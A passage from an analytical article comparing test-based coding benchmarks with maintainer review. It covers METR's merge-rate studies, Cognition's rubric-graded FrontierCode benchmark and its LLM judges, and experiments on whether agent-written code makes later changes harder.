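| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | mainly better code quality than Claude Opus 4 |

The maintainers saw clear differences between the last three models. A leaderboard based on the tests would show these models as nearly equal, because the number of patches that passed differs by at most three between them.

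Patches that maintainers rejected for faulty core functionality have the same problem as the wrong patches that audits have found among those that passed the tests. Better tests could catch many of these, so part of the 24-point gap is unrelated to style or maintainability. Patches rejected only for quality are proofs of concept in the full sense.

### Comparing the two studies

The first study found no mergeable patches, while maintainers in the second accepted more than a third of the passing patches even before the adjustment. The two studies' designs differ in almost every respect.

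| | August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | METR staff | four active maintainers |
| Reviewers knew that an AI wrote the patch | yes | no |
| Issues | 18, of which 15 reviewed | 95 |
| Models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | five, up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Average human patch | over 500 changed lines | about 17 changed lines |
| Tests in the patch | required | excused |
| Passing patches accepted | 0 of 4 | about 39% raw, 58% adjusted |

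The newer models can't account for the whole difference, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested in both studies and the maintainers in the second study accepted some of its patches.

The rule on tests does not by itself explain the count of zero in the first study. All four passing runs had inadequate tests, but every pull request had at least three of the five problems. If the reviewers had ignored problems with tests and formatting, each pull request would still have had at least one other problem, so the count would not have changed.

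The size of the patches seems more important. A typical fix in the second study changes a few lines inside a function that is already documented and part of the project. A change of 17 lines gives the agent few chances to make a mistake. Many of the stdlib-js issues ask for a new function with everything that belongs to it, and a maintainer can object to any of those parts. The second study's acceptance rates therefore apply to small fixes and may well be too high for larger features.

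METR lists several other limits, which could bias the results in different directions. Excusing missing tests helped the agents, but allowing them only one attempt, with no reviewer's comments to respond to, hurt them. The lack of continuous integration could have helped or hurt them. Maintainers had no automatic warning of formatting errors and may have let some through, but in a live project the agent could have read the same warnings and fixed the errors before anyone looked. The study also covers only part of one benchmark and uses one scaffold, which nobody had tuned to produce clean pull requests.

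METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the quality problems, but the results of *SWE-Gate* suggest some caution. The agents in that experiment had an extra requirement in writing, and 221 of their 644 working patches (about a third) still violated it, failing extra tests based on reviewers' comments.

### One wrongly rejected issue in 27

The second study assumes that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, the maintainers reviewed the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). However, OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited from the same benchmark.

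This is partly because OpenAI picked tasks on which its model kept failing, so its figure for the whole benchmark is a minimum of 16.4%. METR's failed patches came from a pilot and a later check, so they were not a random sample either.

The two figures also measure different things. OpenAI's engineers checked whether a task's tests or description could make a correct solution fail, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular failed patch was good enough to merge. A patch that fails an unfair test can also be a bad patch. In its discussion of strengthened tests, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* warns against confusing these two quantities.

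A rough calculation shows that both results can be true. About 42% of the attempts in the second study failed. Suppose that 16.4% of tasks are faulty and that every attempt at them failed. They would then make up 39% of all failures. Suppose also that these attempts all actually solved their issues, and that maintainers would have accepted them at the same rate as passing patches, which was also 39%. Then 39% of 39%, or about 15% of failed patches, would have been mergeable. If instead 5% to 10% of tasks are flawed, as Brand and Denain estimated for Epoch AI, the share would be about 5% to 9%.

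One case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, so it does not conflict with any of these figures or show that the tests are fair.

The main result depends on how many of the failed patches maintainers would have accepted. The adjusted gap shrinks from 24 to about 22 points if they would have accepted 3.7%, and to about 15 points if they would have accepted 15%. METR's correction, based on the one case it found, left its results much the same, but a larger random sample of failed patches would have tested the assumption better.

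### Is the gap growing?

If maintainers' acceptance rises more slowly than benchmark scores, the scores become more misleading with each new model. METR fitted a straight line to each measure by release date and found that the benchmark score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted merge rate. It calls this only suggestive, and the result changes a good deal with the choice of data:

| Data used | Extra yearly rise in benchmark score, in points | Standard error |
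|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Without GPT-5 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only | 23.7 | 10.5 |

With five models, one unusual model can change the slope of the line. GPT-5 came out late in the period and did well on the tests but badly on quality, so it lowers the recent end of the merge-rate line. METR's version without GPT-5 keeps only models that were state of the art when they came out. For scikit-learn, the difference in slopes reverses, with the maintainers' line rising faster. The standard errors also treat the choice of models as fixed, so they understate the uncertainty in the estimates.

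The merge rate rose more slowly than the benchmark score, but it did rise. Without the adjustment, the two trends differed by 15.5 points a year. Combined with the adjusted figure, this implies that the benchmark score rose about 28 points a year and the adjusted merge rate about 18.

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post from March 2026, disputes even that. It compared three descriptions of the merge rates alone: a rising line, a single step at the end of 2024 followed by a constant rate, and one constant rate throughout. It fitted each description to four of the five models and measured the error in predicting the fifth, repeating this for every model. The average squared error was lowest for the constant rate, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the line. The post concludes that language models had not improved at programming for over a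 year.

That is far more than five data points can support. The square roots of the errors give typical misses of 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points, so the constant is better by less than 1.5 points. A line fitted to four points also changes a lot when one of them changes, which puts it at a disadvantage in this kind of test even if there is a real trend. The constant also had a smaller error than the step, which, taken literally, would mean there was no improvement between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where METR saw a large one. The re-analysis does show that the merge rates are too few and too scattered to establish a steady rise.

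Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected that its selection of models mixes companies and product lines instead of following each company's best model. They also pointed out that the selection stops just before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers had found clearly better. METR's version without GPT-5 gives the first objection some support, because the difference in trend there is almost indistinguishable from noise.

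Joel Becker, a co-author of the study, was more optimistic, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. He argued that if AI capabilities double every three to six months, even a two- to tenfold gap closes quickly. METR roughly estimated time horizons, the length of tasks that an agent completes half the time, and found that using maintainers' decisions instead of test results reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's figure about sevenfold and GPT-5's about twentyfold. At Becker's rate, a sevenfold gap takes a little under three doublings, or roughly 8 to 17 months, and a twentyfold gap takes a little over four, or roughly 13 to 26 months. But these are the times agents would need to reach, under maintainer review, the level that tests had already credited them with, and the test-based figures would also have risen by then. The calculation also assumes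 that acceptance by maintainers improves as fast as other capabilities, which the study could not establish.

### Evidence on newer models

Entropic Thoughts wrote in its post that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for any model after Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that still seems to be true. As of mid-November 2026, METR had not published a repeat of the second study in *Notes*, the series in which it appeared.

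A repeat on the same benchmark would also be less informative now. Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5 at 98% on the tasks in SWE-bench Verified that take people less than 15 minutes and 97% on those that take up to an hour. The benchmark score can hardly rise further, so any increase in maintainers' acceptance rate would narrow the gap between the two. At these scores, the model must also be passing most of the tasks that OpenAI judged faulty, and some of those passes may come from memorised fixes.

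The closest newer figures come from benchmarks that include a review in the score. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, reports that Claude Opus 5 passed the behavioural tests on 62.1% of tasks, but only 34.7% when the score also counted bloated code and departures from the project's practices. So 56% of the passes remained, close to METR's adjusted 58% for much older models. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the tasks are different and the reviewers are a panel of two language models. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that involves people more directly. More than 20 open-source maintainers helped to build it, and a solution passes only if it meets every requirement that a maintainer would insist on in code review.

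## Benchmarks that grade whether a change could be merged

METR's maintainers read every patch themselves, which is too slow and expensive to repeat for each new model. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to build maintainers' judgement into an automatic benchmark called FrontierCode. Maintainers write down in advance what they would require in a review, and a set of graders applies those criteria to any patch. Cognition released version 1.0 in June 2026, followed by a revised version 1.1 and then version 2.0 in October.

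### How maintainers write a task

FrontierCode 1.0 has 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. Maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. FrontierCode uses hand-picked material, and some of its tasks combine several pull requests or start from an informal request, whereas every SWE-bench task comes from a single pull request that a program selected.

The agent's prompt contains a short description of the task and the project's guidelines on testing, linting and style. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. Cognition wants the agent to have the same context as a human contributor and to work out the rest from the code.

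FrontierCode's guidelines make missing work easier to interpret than in METR's maintainer study, where nobody had asked the agents for proper tests. The FrontierCode prompt includes a request for tests, and the graders check them, so an agent that submits none has not followed instructions.

The author then writes a rubric, a list of criteria for grading the patch. It covers six aspects: whether the patch solves the problem, whether it breaks anything else, whether it passes the project's build and style checks, whether the agent's own tests are meaningful, whether the patch stays within the scope of the task, and whether the code is well designed and readable.

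Authors also have to test their own rubrics. They first try to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy programmer might, to expose false positives. Then they write a valid solution that differs from the reference, and if it fails, the rubric is too rigid. They also write four solutions of different quality to check that the scores spread out between 0 and 100%. Devin searches for further loopholes, and a researcher at the company reviews every task.

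### Six kinds of grader

- Injected tests are hidden tests of the program's behaviour, as in SWE-bench.
- Commands run the project's own tools, such as the build, the linter or the existing tests. The patch passes if the command finishes without reporting an error.
- "Reverse-classical" tests are the agent's own tests, which the grader runs on the original, unfixed code. They must fail there.
- Scope limits restrict which files the patch may touch and how many lines it may change. A language model can also check that the changes stay within a particular part of a file, such as one function.
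- Adapted tests are hidden tests that a language model edits to fit the agent's solution before the grader runs them.
- Model-judged quality covers what no test can measure. A language model reads the patch with a question from the maintainer, such as whether it follows the project's preferred design, and gives a score that must reach a threshold.

SWE-bench's grader doesn't use the agent's tests, which is a large gap. The reverse-classical check fills it by running those tests on the old code and counting the ones that fail. In the invented file-size library, a new test for "10 MB" counts because it fails on the old code. A test for "10MB" passes on the old code, so it gives no evidence about the fix.

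But a test can also fail on the old code for a trivial reason. If the task requests a new function, any test that calls it fails on the old code because the function doesn't exist yet, however little the test checks.

For some kinds of change, the reverse-classical check is also stricter than real maintainers. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code and found that the tests in most of the merged fixes also passed on the unfixed code. Faster code normally gives the same output, so only a test that measures speed can distinguish the two versions, and only one fix in nine included such a test.

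Adapted tests are a remedy for the narrow tests that auditors found in SWE-bench Verified. In the pylint task, a language model could have replaced `get_annotation` in the hidden tests with the agent's chosen name. But the model must distinguish superficial differences from real ones. If an agent's function returned 10,485,760 for "10 MB" instead of 10,000,000, and the model changed the expected value to match, the adapted test would accept a wrong patch.

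### Scoring an invented patch

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker and gives it a weight. Blockers are faults that would stop a merge. They can concern scope, speed or design as well as correctness. Cognition describes the score as a weighted aggregate of the rubric items, which in its simplest form is

score = 0 if the patch fails any blocker, and otherwise (weight of the criteria passed) ÷ (weight of all criteria).

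Suppose an agent submits the quick patch for the file-size library, with its duplicate loop, and adds a good test for "10 MB". It leaves the manual alone. An invented rubric for the task might give this result:

| Criterion | Blocker? | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests pass | yes | 4 | passed |
| Existing tests and linter pass | yes | 2 | passed |
| Agent's new test fails on the old code | yes | 3 | passed |
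| Patch stays within the size function, its tests and the documentation | yes | 1 | passed |
| Patch calls the existing helper | no | 3 | failed |
| Manual no longer forbids the space | no | 2 | failed |

The patch clears every blocker and scores 10 ÷ 15, or 67%. Without the new test, it would fail one blocker and score 0.

The result also depends heavily on which requirements the maintainer treats as blockers. If calling the existing helper were one of them, the 67% would also become 0.

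Besides the score, the benchmark has a pass rate, the share of attempts that clear every blocker. Because a failed attempt earns nothing,

average score = pass rate × average score of the passing attempts.

The second factor is at most 1, so the pass rate is at least as high as the score. If a model scores 50%, at least half of its attempts met every requirement that the maintainers considered essential. The pass rate is more comparable to METR's merge rate, but companies usually quote the score. Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierCode 1.1*, also charts only the score.

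### Identical output, different code

Cognition illustrates its standards with a task from jsonschema, a C++ project that prints warnings from many places in its code. The agent must write a helper function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and always sends the message to standard error, the channel programs use to report problems. The agent must then use it for every warning in the program.

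Some warnings run over several lines. A blocker requires the whole message to go through the helper, as in this simplified version:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is risky.\n"
              << "Use it only for testing.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the helper and wrote the others directly to `std::cerr`, the C++ name for standard error:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is risky.\n";
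std::cerr << "Use it only for testing.\n";
```

Users see exactly the same text, and no test of the output can tell the two versions apart. The second version nevertheless scores 0.

The blocker is justified because the second version assumes that the helper and `std::cerr` write to the same place. If a maintainer later changes the helper to write warnings to a file, the first line of each message will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. The task was to encapsulate all warnings so that a maintainer could make such a change in one place, and the agent's patch partly defeats that purpose.

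Giving the patch a zero, the same score as one that doesn't compile, is harder to defend. The prompt requires the helper wherever the code prints a warning with the prefix, and only the first line has the prefix, so the agent's reading is at least possible. The repair is also trivial, since someone only has to delete a semicolon and `std::cerr` for each extra line.

The zero is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to measure whether a maintainer could fairly refuse to merge the patch as it stands. It does not measure how much work remains, which METR's reviewers estimated in minutes of repair for each patch. The objection is also a prediction about a change that may never happen, and only experiments with later changes to the code can test it.

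### Scores on versions 1.0 and 1.1

Version 1.0 has three nested sets. Diamond contains the 50 hardest tasks, Main the 100 hardest, and Extended all 150. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 13.4% on Diamond, 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on Diamond and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%.

Because the sets overlap, these figures understate how much the difficulty varies. Main is Diamond plus 50 easier tasks, so the average on those 50 must be 2 × 34.3 − 13.4, or 55.2%. The same reasoning gives the average on the 50 tasks that are only in Extended. Kimi K2.6, the best open model at the time, is included for comparison.

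| Tasks in version 1.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hardest (Diamond) | 13.4% | 3.8% |
| 50 in the middle | 55.2% | 28.2% |
| 50 easiest | 86.8% | 79.0% |

(The last two rows are approximate, since Cognition reports each model at its best level of reasoning effort, which may differ between sets.)

The widely quoted 13% therefore describes only the hardest third of the benchmark. On the easiest third, Opus 4.8 usually met all the essential requirements, and an open model did nearly as well. The hardest tasks were chosen deliberately. According to Latent.Space's *[AINews] FrontierCode* (2026), a newsletter from a contributor to the benchmark, FrontierCode takes its name and inspiration from FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems on which leading models initially scored below 2%.

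Cognition didn't explain in its launch post how it ranked the tasks by difficulty. If it ranked them by models' failures, tasks with faulty rubrics would tend to end up in Diamond, just as broken tasks are concentrated among the failures on SWE-bench Verified.

Scores on Diamond rose quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, also from June, reports a FrontierCode score of 29.3% for Claude Fable 5. It lists Opus 4.8 at 13.4%, which identifies the set as Diamond. On SWE-Bench Pro, which only runs tests, the same two models scored 80.3% and 69.2%. Claude Fable 5 therefore led by 11 points on SWE-Bench Pro and by 16 points on Diamond, the hardest mergeability tasks, where its score was more than double that of Opus 4.8. This compares only two models, but it doesn't suggest that mergeability was lagging.

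Version 1.1 has a Main set of 100 tasks and an Extended set of 150. It distinguishes ordinary internet use from looking up the solution, and a run scores 0 if Cognition flags it for looking up the solution. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on Main and GPT-6 Astra 53.3%. These scores cannot be compared directly with the 34.3% that Opus 4.8 got on Main in version 1.0, because the benchmark changed between versions.

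Small differences within a version don't mean much either. With 100 tasks and an average score near 50%, the standard error from the choice of tasks can be as large as

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 5 percentage points.

Each model attempts every task five times, which reduces the noise from variation between runs but not the uncertainty from having only 100 tasks. Comparisons between models are more precise than individual scores because all the models face the same tasks, but a lead of 1.3 points is still weak evidence that one model is better. Latent.Space mentions questions about variance and reproducibility soon after the launch.

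The models also run in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin. The choice of harness can change a score by more than the gap between two leading models. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% in a harness with only a command line and 50.7% in Codex.

### Version 2.0 and thoroughness

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and stricter criteria than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. The tasks come from 55% more repositories, include security patches and performance improvements, and have 43% more blockers.

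The most important addition is an emphasis on thoroughness, Cognition's word for correctness requirements that the prompt does not state but that an agent can infer from the prompt and the existing code. Cognition gives the example of a bug report that mentions only one place in the code, although a closely related part of the program has the same fault. An agent that is thorough in this sense also finds the unreported fault and repairs the two together.

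In the file-size library, the user might have reported the "10 MB" error for sizes typed on the command line, while a separate function that reads sizes from a settings file has the same fault. Patching only the command-line function would resolve the issue as written, but the program would still reject "10 MB" in the settings file.

This kind of work separates an independent contributor from someone who follows instructions. Many other benchmarks don't test it because their prompts leave nothing to infer. Cognition contrasts its tasks with one from Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose prompt names the algorithm, the features to leave out, the structure of the hidden tests and the exact speed-up required.

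However, a thoroughness criterion closely resembles the wide tests that OpenAI's auditors counted as faults in SWE-bench Verified, because both check for something the prompt does not mention. The difference is that an agent can discover what the thoroughness criterion checks for. It can find the second fault in the file-size library by searching the code, whereas the agents on the SymPy task never saw the other two issues.

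The scope criteria penalise a patch for changing too much and the thoroughness criteria penalise it for changing too little, so some cases will be borderline. An agent that finds a similar but not identical fault nearby has to guess whether the maintainer would want that fixed too, whereas in practice a contributor would ask.

Scores fell for every model that Cognition ran on both versions:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
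|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The eight models were within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 and are 28 points apart on version 2.0. A larger number of blockers does not seem to be enough to explain this. As a rough model, suppose that a patch clears each blocker independently with the same probability. With 43% more blockers, a pass rate *p* would then become

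*p*^1.43.

If the scores are treated as pass rates, Opus 5.5 should have fallen from 54.6% to about 42%, and Kimi K3 from 44.2% to about 31%. Opus 5.5 did slightly better than expected and Kimi K3 did much worse. The new tasks apparently require an ability that the two leading models have and the others mostly lack. It could be thoroughness or the ability to handle larger changes, but the overall scores don't show which.

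The newest result comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the highest score in Anthropic's comparison and 3.6 points above Opus 5.5.

### Language models as judges

Part of every FrontierCode score can depend on a language model's opinion of the code. Such opinions agree with those of experienced programmers more on some questions than on others.

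*ProjDevBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole projects, compared its model judge with human reviewers on whether a submission broke an explicit rule. The judge agreed with the majority of reviewers in 85.2% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Agreement was lower on an open-ended question. For *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026), a study of automated code review, two researchers counted quality problems in 100 patches across 18 categories. The correlations between their counts and the model judges' counts ranged from 0.395 to 0.684. Squared, these correlations mean the judges' counts accounted for 16% to 47% of the variation in the human counts.

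*Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of language models as judges of software, concludes from earlier research that the models' verdicts also depend on the choice of model, the task format and the prompt wording.

FrontierCode's criteria are closer to explicit rules. For example, checking whether every line of a warning goes through one function is a much narrower task than counting a patch's quality problems. Cognition also prefers ordinary tests wherever a program can check a requirement. Its judges should therefore be more reliable than those in the code review study, but the launch post doesn't include their rate of agreement with the maintainers.

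That rate matters because of the rule about blockers. A wrong verdict on a non-blocker costs a patch a few points, while a wrong verdict on a blocker costs it everything. If a judge wrongly fails a good patch on a share *e* of its criteria, and a task has *k* blockers of this kind, the probability that a flawless patch scores 0 is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*,

provided that the errors are independent. With three such blockers, the probability is 14% for an error rate of 5% and 39% for an error rate of 15%. Wrong verdicts in the other direction raise scores, but a bad patch benefits only if it gets past all the other blockers too.

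### Two versions of the 81% claim

Cognition presents FrontierCode as more accurate than its predecessors, but its launch post describes the improvement in two ways. The introduction gives an 81% reduction in the false positive rate compared with SWE-Bench Pro, while a later passage gives an 81% reduction in all misclassifications compared with "other leading benchmarks".

The two claims are very different. Suppose an older benchmark wrongly accepts 10 of every 100 patches and wrongly rejects another 20. Under the first claim, FrontierCode would wrongly accept about 2 and could wrongly reject any number. Under the second, total errors would fall from 30 to about 6.

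A strict benchmark can easily keep false positives low, because each additional blocker reduces the number of bad patches that pass. A grader that rejected everything would have no false positives. When a benchmark gives low scores, its false negatives are more informative, because they show how many of the zeros went to patches that should have passed.

The post attributes the figure to an analysis of agents' runs and charts both error rates, but it doesn't explain who decided which patches were really acceptable, or by what standard. OpenAI did describe how its engineers reached their verdicts on SWE-Bench Pro. Until Cognition publishes a comparable procedure, the 81% is weak evidence for either claim.

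### Private tasks and a maker with its own model

OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro because many of its tasks were public. Cognition does not plan to release FrontierCode's tasks, although it offers to evaluate other companies' models. Secrecy keeps the rubrics out of training data but prevents outsiders from counting the faulty ones. Ganhotra argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail, which should list the hidden requirements its tests assume and include checks for leaked solutions. FrontierCode now checks for leaked solutions. But readers have to rely on Cognition's description of its own quality control for the hidden requirements, which matter more in version 2.0 than in almost any other benchmark.

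Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the company's new coding model with a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within one point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a 64% lower cost. On version 2.0, released less than seven weeks later, SWE-2 lost more than half of its score and fell from third to sixth place among the eight models in the table. This makes it unlikely that Cognition designed the new version to favor its own model.

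The scores show no sign that SWE-2 was tuned to the older tasks, though it might have been. Cognition trained SWE-2 from Kimi K3, so the difference between their scores shows the effect of the extra training. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0. If the training had mainly taught it the peculiarities of the old tasks, its lead should have shrunk on the new ones. The same team produced both versions of the benchmark, so the comparison can't rule out that SWE-2 learned a general style that scores well on this company's rubrics.

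### How the bar compares with real merges

Cognition says that maintainers would approve any pull request that meets the criteria. A patch that scores 0 might still have been merged, because the criteria may be stricter than what maintainers normally require.

The benchmark's bar may be higher than the one projects apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project merged, up from 60% in version 1.0. Cognition says that its reviews often found subtle edge cases in the merged code, and that an automated audit once found a security vulnerability, which the company reported to the project. In such cases, the maintainers had accepted code that Cognition later considered inadequate.

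The 80% does not mean that four in five merged pull requests would fail, because the reference solution for a task that combines several pull requests has to differ from each of them, and some of the other changes may concern only non-blockers. A higher standard than the original review's is also desirable for security patches, but it is then a standard for careful work and no longer describes what projects merge.

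Running the original pull requests through the graders would settle the question, as METR did for its reviewers by having them review the golden patches. The launch post for version 1.0 does not report this test or a score for any other human work. Cognition's researchers solved a random selection of the tasks to check that the instructions were clear and the grading was fair, but the post does not give their results.

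A human score would change how to interpret the latest results. Claude Fable 5.2's 49.1% on version 2.0 would be about half the human score if the original pull requests, which projects accepted, averaged 95%, and about seven-tenths of it if they averaged 70%. Even then, the comparison would mostly be between reviewed final versions and an agent's first drafts.

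## Experiments that build further changes on agent-written code

FrontierCode's zero for the split warning message depends on a prediction about later changes, which cannot be tested by scoring a single task. Two versions that behave identically at merge time pass the same tests, even if one will be much harder to change.

An experiment on maintainability therefore needs a first change and a later change that depends on it. It also needs a comparison, because an agent that fails the later task may just have met a hard task. The cleanest design has the same agent make the same later change to a human version of the code, which gives

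cost of agent-written code = success rate on the human version − success rate on the agent's version.

Records of real projects show how often developers rewrite or revert merged agent-written code, but not what would have happened if a human had made the same change.

### The same later change on two versions

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison from existing benchmarks. Its framework, CodeThread, splits each task into two steps. The researchers delete the bodies of the relevant functions but keep their names and parameters. A language model describes what the missing code should do, and an agent writes it from scratch.

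The agent's version counts only if it passes every pass-to-pass test, which shows that the old behaviour is back, and still fails every fail-to-pass test, which shows that it hasn't already solved the next step. The agent then works on the original benchmark issue twice, once on its own version and once on the human-written one. The benchmark's usual hidden tests score both attempts.

The researchers found 1,377 suitable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, a multilingual relative of SWE-bench, and FeatBench, which consists of feature requests. They ran four models once per task and version. Only 406 tasks had a usable first step from all four models. The success rates for those tasks convert to these counts:

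| Model | Solved on human code | Solved on agent code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 216 (53.2%) | 191 (47.0%) | −6.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 187 (46.1%) | 187 (46.1%) | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 (52.2%) | 173 (42.6%) | −9.6 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 (53.4%) | 192 (47.3%) | −6.2 points |

The average drop was about 5.5 points. The largest on any one benchmark was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. The drop averaged 8.2 points on refactoring tasks and 4.1 points on bug fixes.

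An agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, so some pairs would end differently even on identical code. This noise should favour each version about equally often. Over all the runs, 454 pairs ended differently. The agent succeeded only with the human version in 64% of them and only with the agent-written version in the other 36%, a split too uneven to be explained by chance.

One of the failures comes from a TypeScript project with an option that opens a dialog box. When the agent rewrote the code, it added a property that disabled the option, so clicking it did nothing. The tests for the first step did not detect this. The later issue required another option, and the agent gave it the same property. All nine follow-up tests failed because the dialog never appeared.

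The agent's version was already broken, and the tests were too weak to show it. This is not quite what programmers usually mean by code that is hard to maintain. Patel and colleagues found this pattern more widely. When the agent's first version changed how the code checked inputs or handled errors, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high. But a language model that examined 262 of the failures could trace only 54 to a difference in behaviour in the first version, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

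### Inherited failures

The newest experiment distinguishes code that is awkward to build on from code that is already wrong. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, each with two models, made the second and third changes both on the developers' code and on their own code. Unlike in CodeThread, an agent had to continue from its own code even if that code had failed its tests.

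On average, the agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks on their own code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). For the first change, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so noise is an unlikely explanation. The gap grew to 14.0 points when the tests for earlier changes also had to pass. Pan and colleagues then split the results by the state of the code that the agent inherited from itself:

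| Inherited code | Later tasks | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

The drop in performance is almost entirely in the middle row. In one such case, an agent had to add a function that reads a patch from text. Its code lost the line endings when splitting the text into lines, and failed the hidden tests. On the next task, the agent found its own function, copied the faulty logic and failed again. When the inherited code passed all earlier tests, the agents did about as well on it as on the developers' code.

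This seems to contradict CodeThread, where a gap remained even though every first version had passed its tests. But the two studies had different first steps. CodeThread's agents rewrote existing functions from a description, and could lose any old behaviour that neither the description nor the tests covered. Pan and colleagues' agents mostly made small additions to code that stayed in place, and the developers' versions of these changes had a median of 17 changed lines. The 647 cases are also the ones in which the agent had already done well, so they may involve easier projects. The comparison is fair within that group but provides little evidence about harder work.

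The 14-point figure probably overstates the harm in a well-run project, because the agents never saw the tests they had broken. Continuous integration would have reported the failures before the next change, if somebody had written the tests.

### Structural probes beside functional tests

In *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) decided in advance which designs would cause trouble and wrote programs to detect them, instead of waiting for a later change to fail. Their benchmark has 21 small C++ projects. Each mainly presents one design temptation, such as duplicating existing code, giving one component another's job, or tying together two modules that should stay independent. The starting code offers both a sound solution and a shortcut, and the instructions don't mention the design.

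Hidden functional tests check how the resulting code behaves. A structural probe, a script written for that project, then searches the source code for signs of the shortcut. The patch has to pass both checks.

One case closely resembles the file-size library. The program already parses and validates filters, and the agent must let users type one on a single line, as in `status=open, priority=3`. A good patch turns the line into the program's existing filter representation and passes it to the existing validation code. The probe checks for number conversion, field names and error messages repeated outside the files meant for them. None of the 23 model configurations from four families passed this case.

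Of 483 outcomes, 175 passed both the functional tests and the probe, and 64 passed the functional tests but failed the probe. Zhu and colleagues report the 64 as 13.3% of all outcomes. The 64 outcomes are 27% of the 239 that a conventional benchmark would have accepted.

Not all 64 would necessarily cause trouble. In the most striking case, the agent has to extend an `add` function to four types of number over three steps. Most configurations wrote a separate copy for each type instead of one generic template. The paper's text counts 17 of 23 configurations that passed the tests this way, but one of its tables gives 13. The copies break a sensible rule, but supporting a fifth type would take only one more line. The probe detects the duplicated design, but any resulting difficulty in making later changes is still a prediction.

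Eleven of the projects have several steps, each starting from the agent's previous result. Configurations passed 20.6% of these and 53.5% of the single-step cases. Without a human version for comparison, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the inherited design and how much from harder tasks. The agents also could not compile or run anything, which agents routinely do in practice.

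### Programs that agents extend over many rounds

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on writing programs from scratch and then extending them. Its 36 problems have 196 checkpoints in total. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, searches by code structure, and automatic fixes. An agent whose first version is closely tied to Python must later rewrite much of it. The specifications describe only what users see, so the agent chooses the design. At each checkpoint, the agent starts a fresh session with nothing but its own code.

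None of the 15 models in the main comparison solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all current and earlier tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. It passed all current tests at 28.1% of checkpoints, so inherited failures explain much of the low score here too.

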